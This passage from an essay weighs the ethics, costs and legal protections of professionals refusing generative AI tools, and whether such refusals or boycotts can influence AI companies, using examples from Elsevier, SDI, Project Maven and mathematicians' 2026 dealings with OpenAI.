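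He also points out that if only effects mattered, farmers could make each purchase harmless by raising so many surplus animals that no single purchase could affect production. An AI company could likewise free its customers from blame by building far more data centres than it needed. Few people would accept that a company's worse behaviour makes its customers innocent, which is a good reason to think that effects aren't all that matters.

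Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, doubts that taking part matters if it does nothing to help bring about the outcome. In one of her examples, two starving hikers find a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. Two passers-by have $15 between them, enough for three bars. A third has only a quarter, and adding it would not buy a fourth bar. It would make her a contributor, but Nefsky sees no moral reason for her to add it.

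She similarly argues that if an act matters only because it expresses solidarity, people could hold up a banner instead. Professionals who refuse AI purely to show solidarity with data workers could therefore sign a public statement and keep using AI. Refusing might make the statement more believable, as with Food & Water Watch's promise, but then the refusal matters because it influences other people.

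Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out two conditions for this. It must be possible that the outcome won't happen, at least partly because too few people act, and also possible that it will happen, at least partly because enough people do. Asker gives the example of people bailing out a sinking ship with buckets. If infallible pumps are about to save the ship anyway, no bucketful helps. Without the pumps, a bucketful can help even if the ship's survival doesn't depend on it.

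Refusing AI can help in this sense if abstainers could together slow the construction of data centres, and if it is still uncertain whether enough people will abstain. Both conditions could hold, but that looks unlikely when so many professionals already use AI. They are easier to meet in a single department that is deciding whether to renew a licence. Asker also argues that the account doesn't always supply a reason strong enough to outweigh minor convenience. This is a serious problem for refusers, because they ask people to give up the convenience of AI.

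### Harm already done and harm still to come

Nefsky distinguishes open cases, in which people can still affect the outcome, from closed cases, in which it is already settled. Data annotation involves both. Kenyan workers labelled text for ChatGPT's filter in 2021 and 2022, and cancelling a subscription now cannot spare them that work. But subscriptions may help to pay for annotating the next model's data, and the conditions of that work are not yet settled.

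In a closed case, refusers have to argue that it is wrong in itself to benefit from a past wrong or to associate oneself with it. Nefsky mentions Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who could take a job in chemical weapons research. Someone else will take the job if he doesn't, so the research will go on either way. Many people still think George has a strong reason to turn it down. A person who runs a free downloaded model at home is in a similar position. They don't pay for any more annotation, but they benefit from the annotators' past work.

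In open cases, the argument from expected effects can count against refusing. If the argument holds for annotation, each person who abstains slightly reduces the amount of annotation that companies buy, which could cost workers income, as the withdrawals from Kenya did. People who object to the pay and conditions, but not to the work itself, should hope that abstaining doesn't reduce the number of jobs.

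### Flights, phones and streaming

Critics can also accuse refusers of inconsistency. Many refusers fly to conferences, own phones that depend on badly treated workers, and stream films from data centres. By Hausfather's comparison, a return flight from San Francisco to New York emits about 740 kg of CO2, as much as the lecturer's prompts would in roughly 1,500 years. This doesn't show that using AI is right, since a refuser could fly less. But critics can fairly ask why someone would give up the much smaller source of emissions and keep the larger one.

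The best answer comes from Nefsky's work on climate change. She compares two imaginary people. Ms Lavish drives her SUV for fun most Sundays and often travels for weekend breaks. Ms Green lives in a tiny apartment, rarely drives and last took a holiday two years ago. A drive by Ms Green may produce the same emissions as one by Ms Lavish, but it seems harsh to call Ms Green's drive wrong. Nefsky concludes that people have an "imperfect obligation" to keep their emissions low enough over time, but don't have to justify every emission. A refuser who flies once every few years can meet this obligation without giving up films.

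This answer helps some conditional users as much as it helps refusers, because the imperfect obligation lets people choose what to cut and gives them no special reason to choose AI. A colleague who has a small carbon footprint and sometimes uses AI may meet the obligation just as well as a refuser, while a lecturer who flies every month can't meet it by giving up chatbots.

Inconsistency is a bigger problem for refusers who appeal to complicity. They usually hold that taking part in a wrong is always wrong unless something important justifies it, and that rule would also apply to buying a phone. McMullen and Halteman discuss an even broader version of the problem from the philosopher Ted Warfield, who points out that paying a phone bill supports factory farming because some of the money goes to phone company employees who buy chicken. McMullen and Halteman agree that nobody in a modern economy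 can avoid such connections, but they calculate that a $100 phone bill leads to only about 1.6 cents of extra spending on meat and eggs, so spending the $100 on chicken is far worse.

Considering degree in the same way doesn't obviously favour someone who refuses AI but buys phones, since phone users also benefit directly from badly treated workers. A better defence is that AI is easier to do without. Many people can't do their jobs without a phone, whereas everyone worked without ChatGPT until late 2022. This defence weakens as employers come to expect AI use, and it doesn't cover someone who replaces a working phone every year.

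### What remains if the effect is close to nil

If one person's refusal changes almost nothing, the proportionality argument fails for anyone who benefits from AI, because even a small benefit outweighs a harm of nearly zero. This weakens the case for refusal most for heavy users of agents. Their electricity use was large enough to weigh against the benefits, but it counts only if abstaining would reduce it.

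Refusers can still make the complicity argument if they object to paying for a wrong or benefiting from it, and don't claim to prevent it. They then have to defend the principle that paying or benefiting is wrong even when it makes no difference, which George's case supports but doesn't prove. The principle also explains one's own refusal better than it supports criticising a colleague's use, because the colleague's prompts leave the data workers no worse off.

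Professional standards can also apply even if one person's refusal makes no difference. Researchers must follow many rules, such as a requirement to use open and reproducible software, even when a single breach would hurt nobody. But a single use of AI that does no harm doesn't break Guest and her co-authors' principle that the use of AI must not harm people or the environment. To rule out such uses, the principle would have to apply to products and forbid those whose makers cause serious harm.

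The arguments from solidarity and from keeping the choice open depend on what other people do, so they are strongest in small groups. A lecturer has almost no chance of stopping a data centre, but could cast the deciding vote when a department of forty chooses whether to require AI in its courses.

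## What refusing costs the professional and the public

People who refused AI tools early on often added that the tools saved them no time. In early 2025 good evidence supported this, at least for experienced programmers. As of late 2026 there is much more evidence that the tools help, so refusing them means giving up more than it did before.

### Time saved in programming

The trial that Balaam cites comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

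In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers now took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, though both margins of error were wide enough that AI may have made no difference.

METR calls the results of the second experiment an unreliable signal and thinks they probably underestimate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part.

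METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes it quick to build things that weren't worth building before, such as an interactive dashboard for a small set of data. METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

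Epoch AI examined code contributed to the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor's output would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. But AI models made those time estimates, and a large amount of code isn't necessarily valuable.

These results allow rough estimates for both sides of the proportionality argument. At Hiller's rate, a year of agent use as heavy as Hausfather's causes about 160 hours of serious harm. The table shows how many hours a programmer would save in a year, assuming 1,840 working hours and the same effect on every task.

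| Effect of AI on the work | Hours saved in a year |
|---|---|
| Tasks take 19% longer (first METR trial) | about 290 lost |
| Tasks take 4% less time (new recruits, second trial) | about 80 |
| Tasks take 18% less time (original developers, second trial) | about 400 |
| Work is worth 1.4 times as much (low end of METR's survey) | about 740 |

An hour of severe suffering is much worse than an hour of extra work, so saving 80 hours would not justify that much use, and saving 400 might not either. The comparison is crude, because Hiller's rate rests on a rough estimate and abstaining may not prevent all of the harm. Someone who uses agents as heavily as Hausfather may also gain more than METR's participants did. Even so, heavy users can't assume that the benefit outweighs the harm. The lecturer's chatbot use is much easier to justify, because saving five minutes a working day adds up to 19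 hours a year, against 13 minutes of expected harm.

### What AI contributes to research

A biologist who refuses generative AI can still look up a protein structure predicted by AlphaFold, and a meteorologist can still use a forecasting model trained on weather records. The achievements of specialised models are therefore a weak argument against refusing generative AI.

Recent results in mathematics and computer science are harder for refusers to dismiss, because they came from large general-purpose models. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠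 VNP. The question, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed these proofs that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

A mathematician who refuses AI on principle gives up the chance to work this way, though an ordinary subscription doesn't include a company's internal models. Mathematicians also disagree about how much such results matter. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that the real goal is understanding. A mathematician who shares that view loses less by refusing AI and working more slowly. This defence is weaker in applied research, where people may need the answer itself.

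### AI's claimed climate benefits

Defenders of AI often answer the environmental objection by pointing to emissions that AI could prevent. The IEA estimated in 2025 that wide use of existing AI applications could prevent emissions in 2035 equal to about 5% of the energy-related total. That is several times what it expects data centres to emit that year. But businesses may not adopt these applications as widely as the estimate assumes.

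The savings would come from running power grids, factories, buildings and vehicles more efficiently. Forecasting and control systems, rather than chatbots, would do much of this work. If a model predicts tomorrow's wind accurately, for example, a grid operator can keep fewer gas plants on standby. People could have these benefits without generative AI, so they don't offset the emissions from writing emails with it.

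Generative models can help the climate indirectly by speeding up the work of people like Hausfather. If an analysis he did with an agent led a company to avoid 100 tonnes of CO2, that would outweigh the emissions from about 270 years of his AI use. He could credit AI with the whole reduction only if the analysis would not have happened without it.

### Who bears the loss

People who refuse to draft routine emails with AI mainly inconvenience themselves, because they spend a little longer typing. The harm avoided and the benefit lost are both small, so others have little reason to object.

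A clinician's refusal can seriously harm a patient. Someone injured by a drug interaction probably never learns that an AI system would have caught it. But some tools that improve care aren't generative, so a doctor can refuse to have a chatbot write up consultations and still use a conventional program that checks prescriptions.

A patient in an emergency usually has only one doctor, whereas if one mathematician doesn't prove a theorem, another may prove it next month. Climate modellers are somewhere between the two. Their work may matter to millions of people, but if one team takes an extra year, another may publish a similar result first. The objection that one person's abstention makes no difference to AI's harms therefore also applies to its benefits.

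Students' losses are less clear. A student whose teacher won't use AI may wait longer for feedback, or leave without knowing how to use tools that employers expect them to know, but may also learn more by writing without help. Colleagues take on more work if the refuser's AI-dependent tasks are reassigned to them, which the law firm FordHarrison lists among the ways an employer might accommodate an objector.

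### Pressure to use AI at work

Some employers now require staff to use AI. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site, describes an internet company in Shenzhen that expects AI to generate over 80% of its programmers' code and lowers their quarterly ratings if they fall short. It also cites a report that the consultancy Accenture had linked promotion to AI use. *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) covers a survey in which 37% of American workers worried about falling behind colleagues if they didn't use AI. Many scientists in the *Nature* poll shared this fear.

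Usage targets can be wasteful even for an employer that wants its staff to use AI. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a medical device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Of those queries, 31% were repeated or had nothing to do with work. When the company lowered the target to 100, queries fell by 30%, and repeated or unrelated queries made up about 90% of the drop. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

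If every employee sent exactly 200 queries, about 310,000 a month would be pointless. At 0.3 Wh each, they would use 93 kWh, about as much as an American home uses in three days. The company was wasting far more of its employees' time than electricity. Someone who refuses AI could meet such a target with junk queries, but that would add to the use they object to. Cost may end some of these policies, since The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reports that employers are changing their incentives as the bills arrive.

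Refusing is also difficult when AI comes with software that everyone must use. *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* (Mollman, 2026) reports that the University of Kentucky has given its whole campus Microsoft's Copilot. David Durman, who edits grant applications there, turns off AI features wherever he can, including the answers in Google's search results. Not every product allows this, and a colleague may still paste his work into a chatbot.

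### Protection in American law

In September 2026, Durman, a humanist, won an exemption from personally using AI at work. He argued that AI harms people's livelihoods, the environment and human creativity. Erin Maus, a software engineer and Unitarian Universalist in North Carolina, had obtained an exemption in May on religious, environmental and ethical grounds. Nugent (2026) points out in *The right to not use AI at work* that neither case sets a legal precedent, because both employers agreed to the exemptions.

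Both relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which requires employers to accommodate religious practices unless doing so causes undue hardship. The law can also protect non-religious moral convictions that people hold as others hold a faith, but not personal preferences or political and economic views. A programmer who stopped using AI after reading about data centres may therefore have no claim, while a colleague with the same environmental worry and a long-standing humanist commitment may have a good one.

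Since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Groff v. DeJoy*, an employer that denies a request for religious accommodation must show that granting it would substantially increase its costs. This standard helps refusers now, but it may help them less as AI becomes more useful and exemptions cost employers more. Evan Peña, a lawyer interviewed by HR Dive (2026), imagines a customer service worker who resolves 40 requests a day with AI and a colleague, exempted from using it, who resolves three. An employer could argue that the colleague isn't doing the job.

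Even a successful request may cover little more than a worker's own use. Durman may still have to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through websites that run on it. The university can also review the arrangement as his job changes.

### Protection of belief in British law

Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. In January 2020 an employment tribunal in Norwich ruled that Jordi Casamitjana's ethical veganism was such a belief. He had worked for an animal welfare charity, the League Against Cruel Sports. UK Human Rights Blog's *Employment Tribunal provides reasoning in ethical veganism case* (2020) sets out the five conditions that the judge applied, which come from an earlier case, *Grainger v Nicholson*. The belief must:

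1. be genuine;
2. be more than an opinion based on the information available at present;
3. concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour;
4. be cogent, serious, cohesive and important;
5. deserve respect in a democracy, fit with human dignity and leave other people's fundamental rights intact.

The judge had plenty of evidence that Casamitjana lived by his belief. He would walk for up to an hour rather than take a bus, because the bus might hit insects or birds.

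No tribunal had ruled on opposition to AI when the payroll and HR company Cintra published *The AI Conscientious Objector*. Someone who refuses AI on environmental grounds could cite *Grainger*, in which, as Personnel Today explains, the appeal tribunal protected a deeply held belief in a duty to act on climate change. *Grainger*'s second condition, however, requires a belief rather than an opinion based on the information currently available. An objection that rests mainly on how much water a prompt uses would have trouble meeting that condition, since a new measurement could remove the grounds for it. A belief that people must not benefit from exploitation doesn't depend on a measurement in the same way.

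Refusers often give several reasons, which could also count against them. According to the law firm Clarkslegal, another tribunal declined to protect vegetarianism partly because people adopt it for so many different reasons that it lacked cohesion. An employer might make the same argument about refusing AI, which people do over carbon, copyright, wages and lost skills. A claimant would have a stronger case if they showed how their objections follow from one conviction.

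The *Casamitjana* ruling doesn't bind other tribunals, and it decided only whether the law could protect his belief. The League had dismissed him after he told colleagues about the investments in its pension fund. The two sides settled before any tribunal ruled on whether the dismissal was discrimination. In the consent judgment, *Mr J Casamitjana Costa v League Against Cruel Sports* (2020), the League accepted that he had done nothing wrong.

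The right to hold a belief is also stronger than the right to act on it. Simmons & Simmons' *Veganism as a protected belief* (2020) explains that employers must make reasonable adjustments for disabilities but not for philosophical beliefs. But a rule that puts people with a protected belief at a disadvantage may be indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A hospital that requires an AI safety check could probably justify its rule more easily than an office that requires 200 queries a month.

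An employer can also ask staff to learn about AI without asking them to approve of it. Cintra gives the example of an employee who objected to an awareness session that included drafting a letter with AI. An employer could let that person attend the session but skip the exercise.

### Academic freedom and union agreements

Academics have some protection that other employees lack, because academic freedom generally covers the choice of research methods and much of how a lecturer teaches. A university would struggle to justify ordering a researcher to analyse interviews with a chatbot. Academic freedom gives them less protection over administrative software or a syllabus that a department sets collectively. It also protects colleagues who want to use AI, so refusers have reason to claim the right to refuse only for themselves, as the educators' letter does.

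Union agreements can protect people who refuse AI tools, whatever their reasons. After their 2023 strike, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI software. A writer could refuse over annotators' pay or simply out of dislike for the tools, without having to prove a sincere belief. But such agreements protect only the people they cover, and unions have to renegotiate them when they expire.

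### What refusers owe the people they serve

Medicine has long dealt with professionals who object on moral grounds to part of their job. A doctor who objects to abortion can usually decline to perform one, except in an emergency. In return, professional rules commonly call for the doctor to tell the patient about the objection and make sure she can get care elsewhere, often by referring her.

Professionals who refuse AI usually object to the tool rather than the service. A patient can still get a diagnosis from a doctor who avoids chatbots, and a client can still get a translation from someone who works without AI. A duty to refer them elsewhere arises only when refusing would make the service significantly worse, slower or more expensive.

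In those cases, refusers should say so early enough for the other person to choose. A statistician who needs three months for work that a colleague could finish in a week with an AI agent should tell the charity paying for it. A doctor who won't use a tool known to prevent serious errors should arrange for a colleague to run the check, and in an emergency should use the tool if nobody else can. A teacher could point students to another course or a library workshop on AI. A refuser also shouldn't leave the same colleague to do all the AI work without taking on some of that colleague's other duties.

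Some medical objectors reject referral because they think it makes them complicit in what follows. People who refuse AI because they object to any part in exploitation might say the same about handing a task to a colleague who uses it. Refusing to hand over the task is more consistent with their objection, but other people bear the consequences, and a patient who needs the safety check has not agreed to go without it. A professional who can neither use the tool nor let someone else use it should avoid jobs in which people's safety depends on it.

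## Whether professional standing can change how AI companies behave

An AI company loses the same $20 a month whether a plumber or a professor cancels a subscription. Professors may still have more influence over the company because of their professional standing, meaning their credibility, scarce skills and institutional position. They can refuse to work with the company, criticise it in public, set norms for their field, influence what their university buys, and advise governments.

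### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes supplier or an employee resigns. Voice means trying to change the organisation by complaining, organising or bargaining. Refusing AI tools is a form of exit, while conditional users who press for better rules use voice.

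When customers leave, a company loses money, but its managers may not learn why they left. Complaints give reasons, but managers can ignore them if the people complaining never leave. Hirschman thought that complaints work better when the people making them could credibly leave. He also saw that the most demanding customers often leave first, and that the organisation then hears less criticism. If every scientist who worries about the electricity chatbots use gave them up, AI companies would have fewer customers asking about it.

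Refusers can argue that refusing makes their criticism more believable, because they have given up something useful and nobody can accuse them of depending on the product they criticise. Users can reply that they know the tools better. A programmer who works with an agent every day will notice if it starts making twice as many model calls for the same job. Users can also bargain with their future payments, while refusers can bargain only if they would come back on certain terms, and many wouldn't.

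### What a boycott would cost an AI company

If all 1,302 verified signatories of *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* had been paying $20 a month for a chatbot and then cancelled, AI companies would lose about $312,000 a year. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing, or about $312,000 every two and a half minutes. The real loss would be smaller, because many of the signatories probably never paid for a chatbot.

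The table also includes some larger groups. About 8,000 people endorsed a declaration by leading mathematicians in September 2026. The university system is hypothetical, as is its bulk price of $2 a month per person.

| Who cancels | Revenue lost per year | Time Anthropic needs to take in as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1,302 educators, at $20 a month | $312,000 | 2.5 minutes |
| 8,000 mathematicians, at $20 a month | $1.9 million | 15 minutes |
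| A university system with 500,000 students and staff, at $2 a month | $12 million | 1.5 hours |
| 2.8 million subscribers, at $20 a month | $680 million | 3.7 days |

The last row shows what it would take to cut Anthropic's revenue by 1%. A boycott on that scale would need the general public to take part, and professionals would matter mainly by persuading others to join.

### The Elsevier boycott and university purchasing

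Mathematicians led an earlier boycott in 2012 against Elsevier, a large academic publisher, through an online petition called The Cost of Knowledge. Signatories could pledge not to publish in Elsevier's journals, review papers for them or do editorial work. Aaronson, in *The battle against Elsevier gains momentum*, describes a report in which the investment firm Exane Paribas said the boycott had lowered the share price of Elsevier's parent company. The firm presented this as a chance to buy, because it fully expected the price to recover.

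Within weeks, Elsevier stopped supporting an American bill that would have limited free access to publicly funded research, but its business survived intact. Four years later, Heyman, Moors and Storms wrote in *On the Cost of Knowledge* (2016) that commercial publishers had adapted quite successfully and arguably remained key players.

Elsevier needed the academics who boycotted it more than AI companies need the professionals who refuse their tools. Academics write and review its articles without pay, so each pledge to boycott deprived it of articles and reviews as well as goodwill. When a professional refuses to use an AI tool, the company mainly loses a customer, and it may already have trained its models on that professional's published work.

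Outsiders can also check whether academics keep a promise not to publish somewhere. Heyman and his co-authors did this for chemistry and psychology, each with about 500 signatories. As Digital Scholarship quotes them, they tracked signatories' later publications through Google Scholar, LinkedIn, laboratory websites and similar sources. Nobody can look up whether a lecturer who signed a letter against AI still uses chatbots, so a company has less reason to take such a pledge seriously.

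Some years later, scientists at the University of California boycotted Elsevier after talks between the university and the publisher broke down. The university had wanted one deal to cover both subscriptions and open-access publishing, which lets anyone read an article without paying. Khoo predicted in *Boycotting Elsevier Is Not Enough* that the publisher would probably survive this boycott too. It did, but in 2021 it signed an agreement that made articles by the university's authors open access by default. The 2012 boycott by individuals never won terms like that, probably because it lacked what the university had, which was a large budget controlled by a single buyer and a clear statement of what would bring that buyer back.

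A university system could bargain with an AI supplier in the same way. A supplier deciding whether to accept a condition will weigh the cost of meeting it against the value of the contract, so the $12 million contract in the table could matter even though it is still tiny next to Anthropic's revenue. If reporting a product's electricity use cost $200,000 a year, a supplier would have good reason to do it for $12 million, but none to do it for a few hundred lecturers who each cancelled without explanation.

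The university could ask for the average electricity and water used per task, including agent tasks, and for the location of the data centres involved. It could also require the names and pay rates of annotation contractors, and a way for staff to switch AI features off. Google's measurements of Gemini suggest that a supplier could produce the energy figures. A supplier might still refuse for fear that every other customer would ask for the same. If it did answer, a university without the right to audit the answers would have to trust them.

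Staff who refuse AI tools could strengthen a university's bargaining position with the company that sells them. A university can threaten to drop a product only if it could manage without it, which is easier when many of its staff already do. But the purchasing office also needs users who can say which features matter and which rival product could replace it.

But professionals first have to persuade their own institution. The Dutch letter, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), called on universities to reconsider their direct financial relationships with AI companies. A year later, Radboud University's board had not replied.

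### Physicists who refused Star Wars money

In the best-known refusal by scientists in recent American history, researchers turned down money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). President Reagan proposed SDI in 1983 as a system to shoot down nuclear missiles, and critics nicknamed it Star Wars. Its managers began recruiting university researchers in 1985 and quickly received about three thousand inquiries.

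Opponents at the University of Illinois and Cornell answered with a pledge not to seek or accept SDI funds. In the text, which the American Physical Society reproduces, the signatories relied openly on professional standing, arguing that researchers who took part would lend their institution's name to a programme of "dubious scientific validity" just when its backers wanted prestigious universities to help win votes in Congress.

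The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported that the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses by that October, and that at 12 of them a majority of the physics faculty had signed. According to a September 1986 news item reprinted in the optics magazine OPN, over 6,500 scientists had pledged, including 57% of the professors in the country's top 20 physics departments. No open letter by academics against AI has come close to attracting that share of the professors in a field's leading departments.

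The physicists' critics could still object that petitions attract people who already agree. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, dealt with this by hiring a polling firm to telephone 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's membership list. Those physicists opposed the programme by nearly two to one (Physics Today, 1986). Professionals who object to AI have no equivalent survey. The *Nature* poll of scientists relied on volunteers, and a random sample might be more or less hostile to AI.

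SDI's defenders also organised. A group led by Frederick Seitz of Rockefeller University told a Senate subcommittee that thousands of scientists agreed with it, though Physics Today counted around 90 who had signed up.

Congress then gave the programme $3.5 billion for the 1987 financial year, 27% less than the $4.8 billion the administration had requested. Scribner's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* points to sobering studies by respected experts and to anger in Congress over the administration's new reading of the 1972 treaty on missile defence. One influential study came from the American Physical Society. It cast doubt on several of the programme's fundamental assumptions about laser and particle-beam weapons, according to Gwynne's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*.

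The experts' studies would have mattered without a pledge, and the treaty dispute had nothing to do with one. The pledge may have helped by showing Congress how many leading physicists shared the doubts. It is less likely to have left the programme short of researchers, given those three thousand inquiries. If so, it worked mainly by expressing the signatories' objections, even though they had promised to refuse to take part.

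Some critics of SDI also objected to the pledge. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina expressed deep concern about the programme's goals but urged "extreme caution" about pressing colleagues to refuse SDI funding. Professionals who want their whole department to refuse AI face the same objection.

### Google's employees and Project Maven

Employees can withhold skills their company needs every day. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and a few resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

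In this case professionals' objections clearly changed what a technology company did. The protesters wrote the software, and Google would have struggled to replace them if many had left. But other contractors carried on with Maven, and in February 2025 Google dropped the commitment on weapons from its principles. By then AI had become far more important to the company, and it had never made the commitment legally binding.

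A lecturer who refuses to use Gemini has far less bargaining power than a Google engineer. Outside the companies, the people whose position is closest to the engineer's are the experts AI developers pay to write and check difficult material, and the academics who collaborate with developers on research. A chemist who stopped testing a model's answers would withhold expertise that is harder to replace than a $20 monthly subscription.

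### Whether refusing makes a critic more believable

In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016) tested part of the refusers' claim about credibility with two large online surveys of Americans. They varied what they told people about a climate researcher's carbon footprint, then asked how credible the researcher was and whether people intended to follow the researcher's advice. According to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016), people were more likely to follow advice on personal energy use from researchers who kept their own footprints small. The effect on credibility was similar for male and female scientists.

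The same team then tested whether a scientist's footprint also affects support for public policy. According to Indiana University's *Study shows individual climate action boosts systemic change* (2019), they showed 3,600 participants one of six policy proposals. People supported a proposal more when the researcher advocating it had a low footprint. In a second study, a researcher with a large footprint who then reduced it recovered most of the lost credibility.

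These results partly support refusers. Someone who calls for limits on data centres while running AI agents all day may persuade fewer people. But the participants judged researchers on their carbon footprint, and giving up a chatbot barely changes it. The experiments therefore suggest that a refuser who still flies to conferences is easier to discredit than an AI user who takes the train.

Participants also reported only what they thought and intended right after reading a short description. Attari and her co-authors left open whether the effect lasts and whether it extends to lawmakers. It is even less certain that it extends to managers of AI companies, because they can read a critic's evidence for themselves.

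Another experiment supports the users' side. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether scientists lose credibility merely by taking a public position. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation by one of Kotcher's co-authors, reports that in the summer of 2014, over 1,200 American adults read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him. The posts reflected six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*.

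Wilson could discuss policy options, urge people to act or even make a specific recommendation without losing credibility. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports one exception, a post in favour of building new nuclear power plants. The post may have hurt his credibility because nuclear power is so contested, but one unpopular example isn't enough to show that.

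So a scientist who uses AI can probably criticise AI companies without losing the public's trust, if the demand isn't too divisive. Asking a company to publish its electricity use seems safe, but calling for a ban on chatbots in schools may be closer to the nuclear case. Neither team studied AI or compared critics who refuse a product with critics who use it.

The two kinds of credibility can conflict, as they do for Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians. In *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, Howlett (2026) singles him out among the critics of AI companies because he had been optimistic about AI in mathematics for years. A few months earlier, he had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video, which he now called "that infamous advertisement". His criticism attracted attention partly because he knew the tools and had praised them.

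On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the risk that AI poses to human survival. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, says that people often dismiss such warnings as hype from AI companies or a way to protect their interests, whereas mathematicians can judge the danger independently. Tao supported the letter but was not eligible to sign because he had collaborated with AI companies. At least for this letter, then, independence meant distance from the industry, which a professional can keep while still using a chatbot.

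### What mathematicians won from OpenAI

Mathematicians provide the best recent test of whether professional standing can influence AI companies, because the companies use famous mathematical problems to demonstrate their models. Mathematicians began by trying to set norms in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), dated 2 June and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. Harris, who co-wrote the declaration, explains in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that mathematicians feared industry publicity was distorting their field's main purpose of expanding human understanding.

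The declaration gave OpenAI a reason to mention mathematicians' worries, but not to slow down. OpenAI first responded in August, in a press release that announced solutions to ten research problems and expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people with concerns, including the declaration's signatories. Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* quotes both statements.

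On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians were already angry about the company's behaviour. *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, covers accusations by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. He said that OpenAI had pressed him not to credit a co-author from its rival Anthropic. He also wondered whether the company had drawn on work he had done with its programming agent, Codex, an accusation only a Codex user could have made.

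Three days later Tao posted *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) on behalf of 25 Fields medallists, including himself. They put understanding ahead of solved problems, and complain that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. They do not mention electricity, water or data workers, and do not promise to stop using AI.

Signatures passed 7,000 within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). OpenAI then asked several prominent mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. OpenAI announced the arrangement on 21 September in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and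 Artificial Intelligence*, where it also said that its new internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026), who signed the declaration and belongs to the group, argues for talking to AI companies. He says OpenAI's response to the declaration originally prompted AGMAI. He admits that companies may ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. But mathematicians had complained about how OpenAI released results, so he thought it would be hypocritical to stay silent when the company asked how to do better. He also thought that refusing to talk would make it easy to portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites".

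Jerome Buzzi replied beneath the article that companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had been "interested in the slightest" in academic standards. He thought mathematicians would do better to organise themselves.

AGMAI published its recommendations on 29 September, after over 600 people answered its request for views. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. If they do so anyway, AGMAI wants them to release significant results as soon as possible, cite related work properly and publish the prompts. It also wants them to help pay for understanding the proofs, through existing non-profit institutions that would decide how to spend the money.

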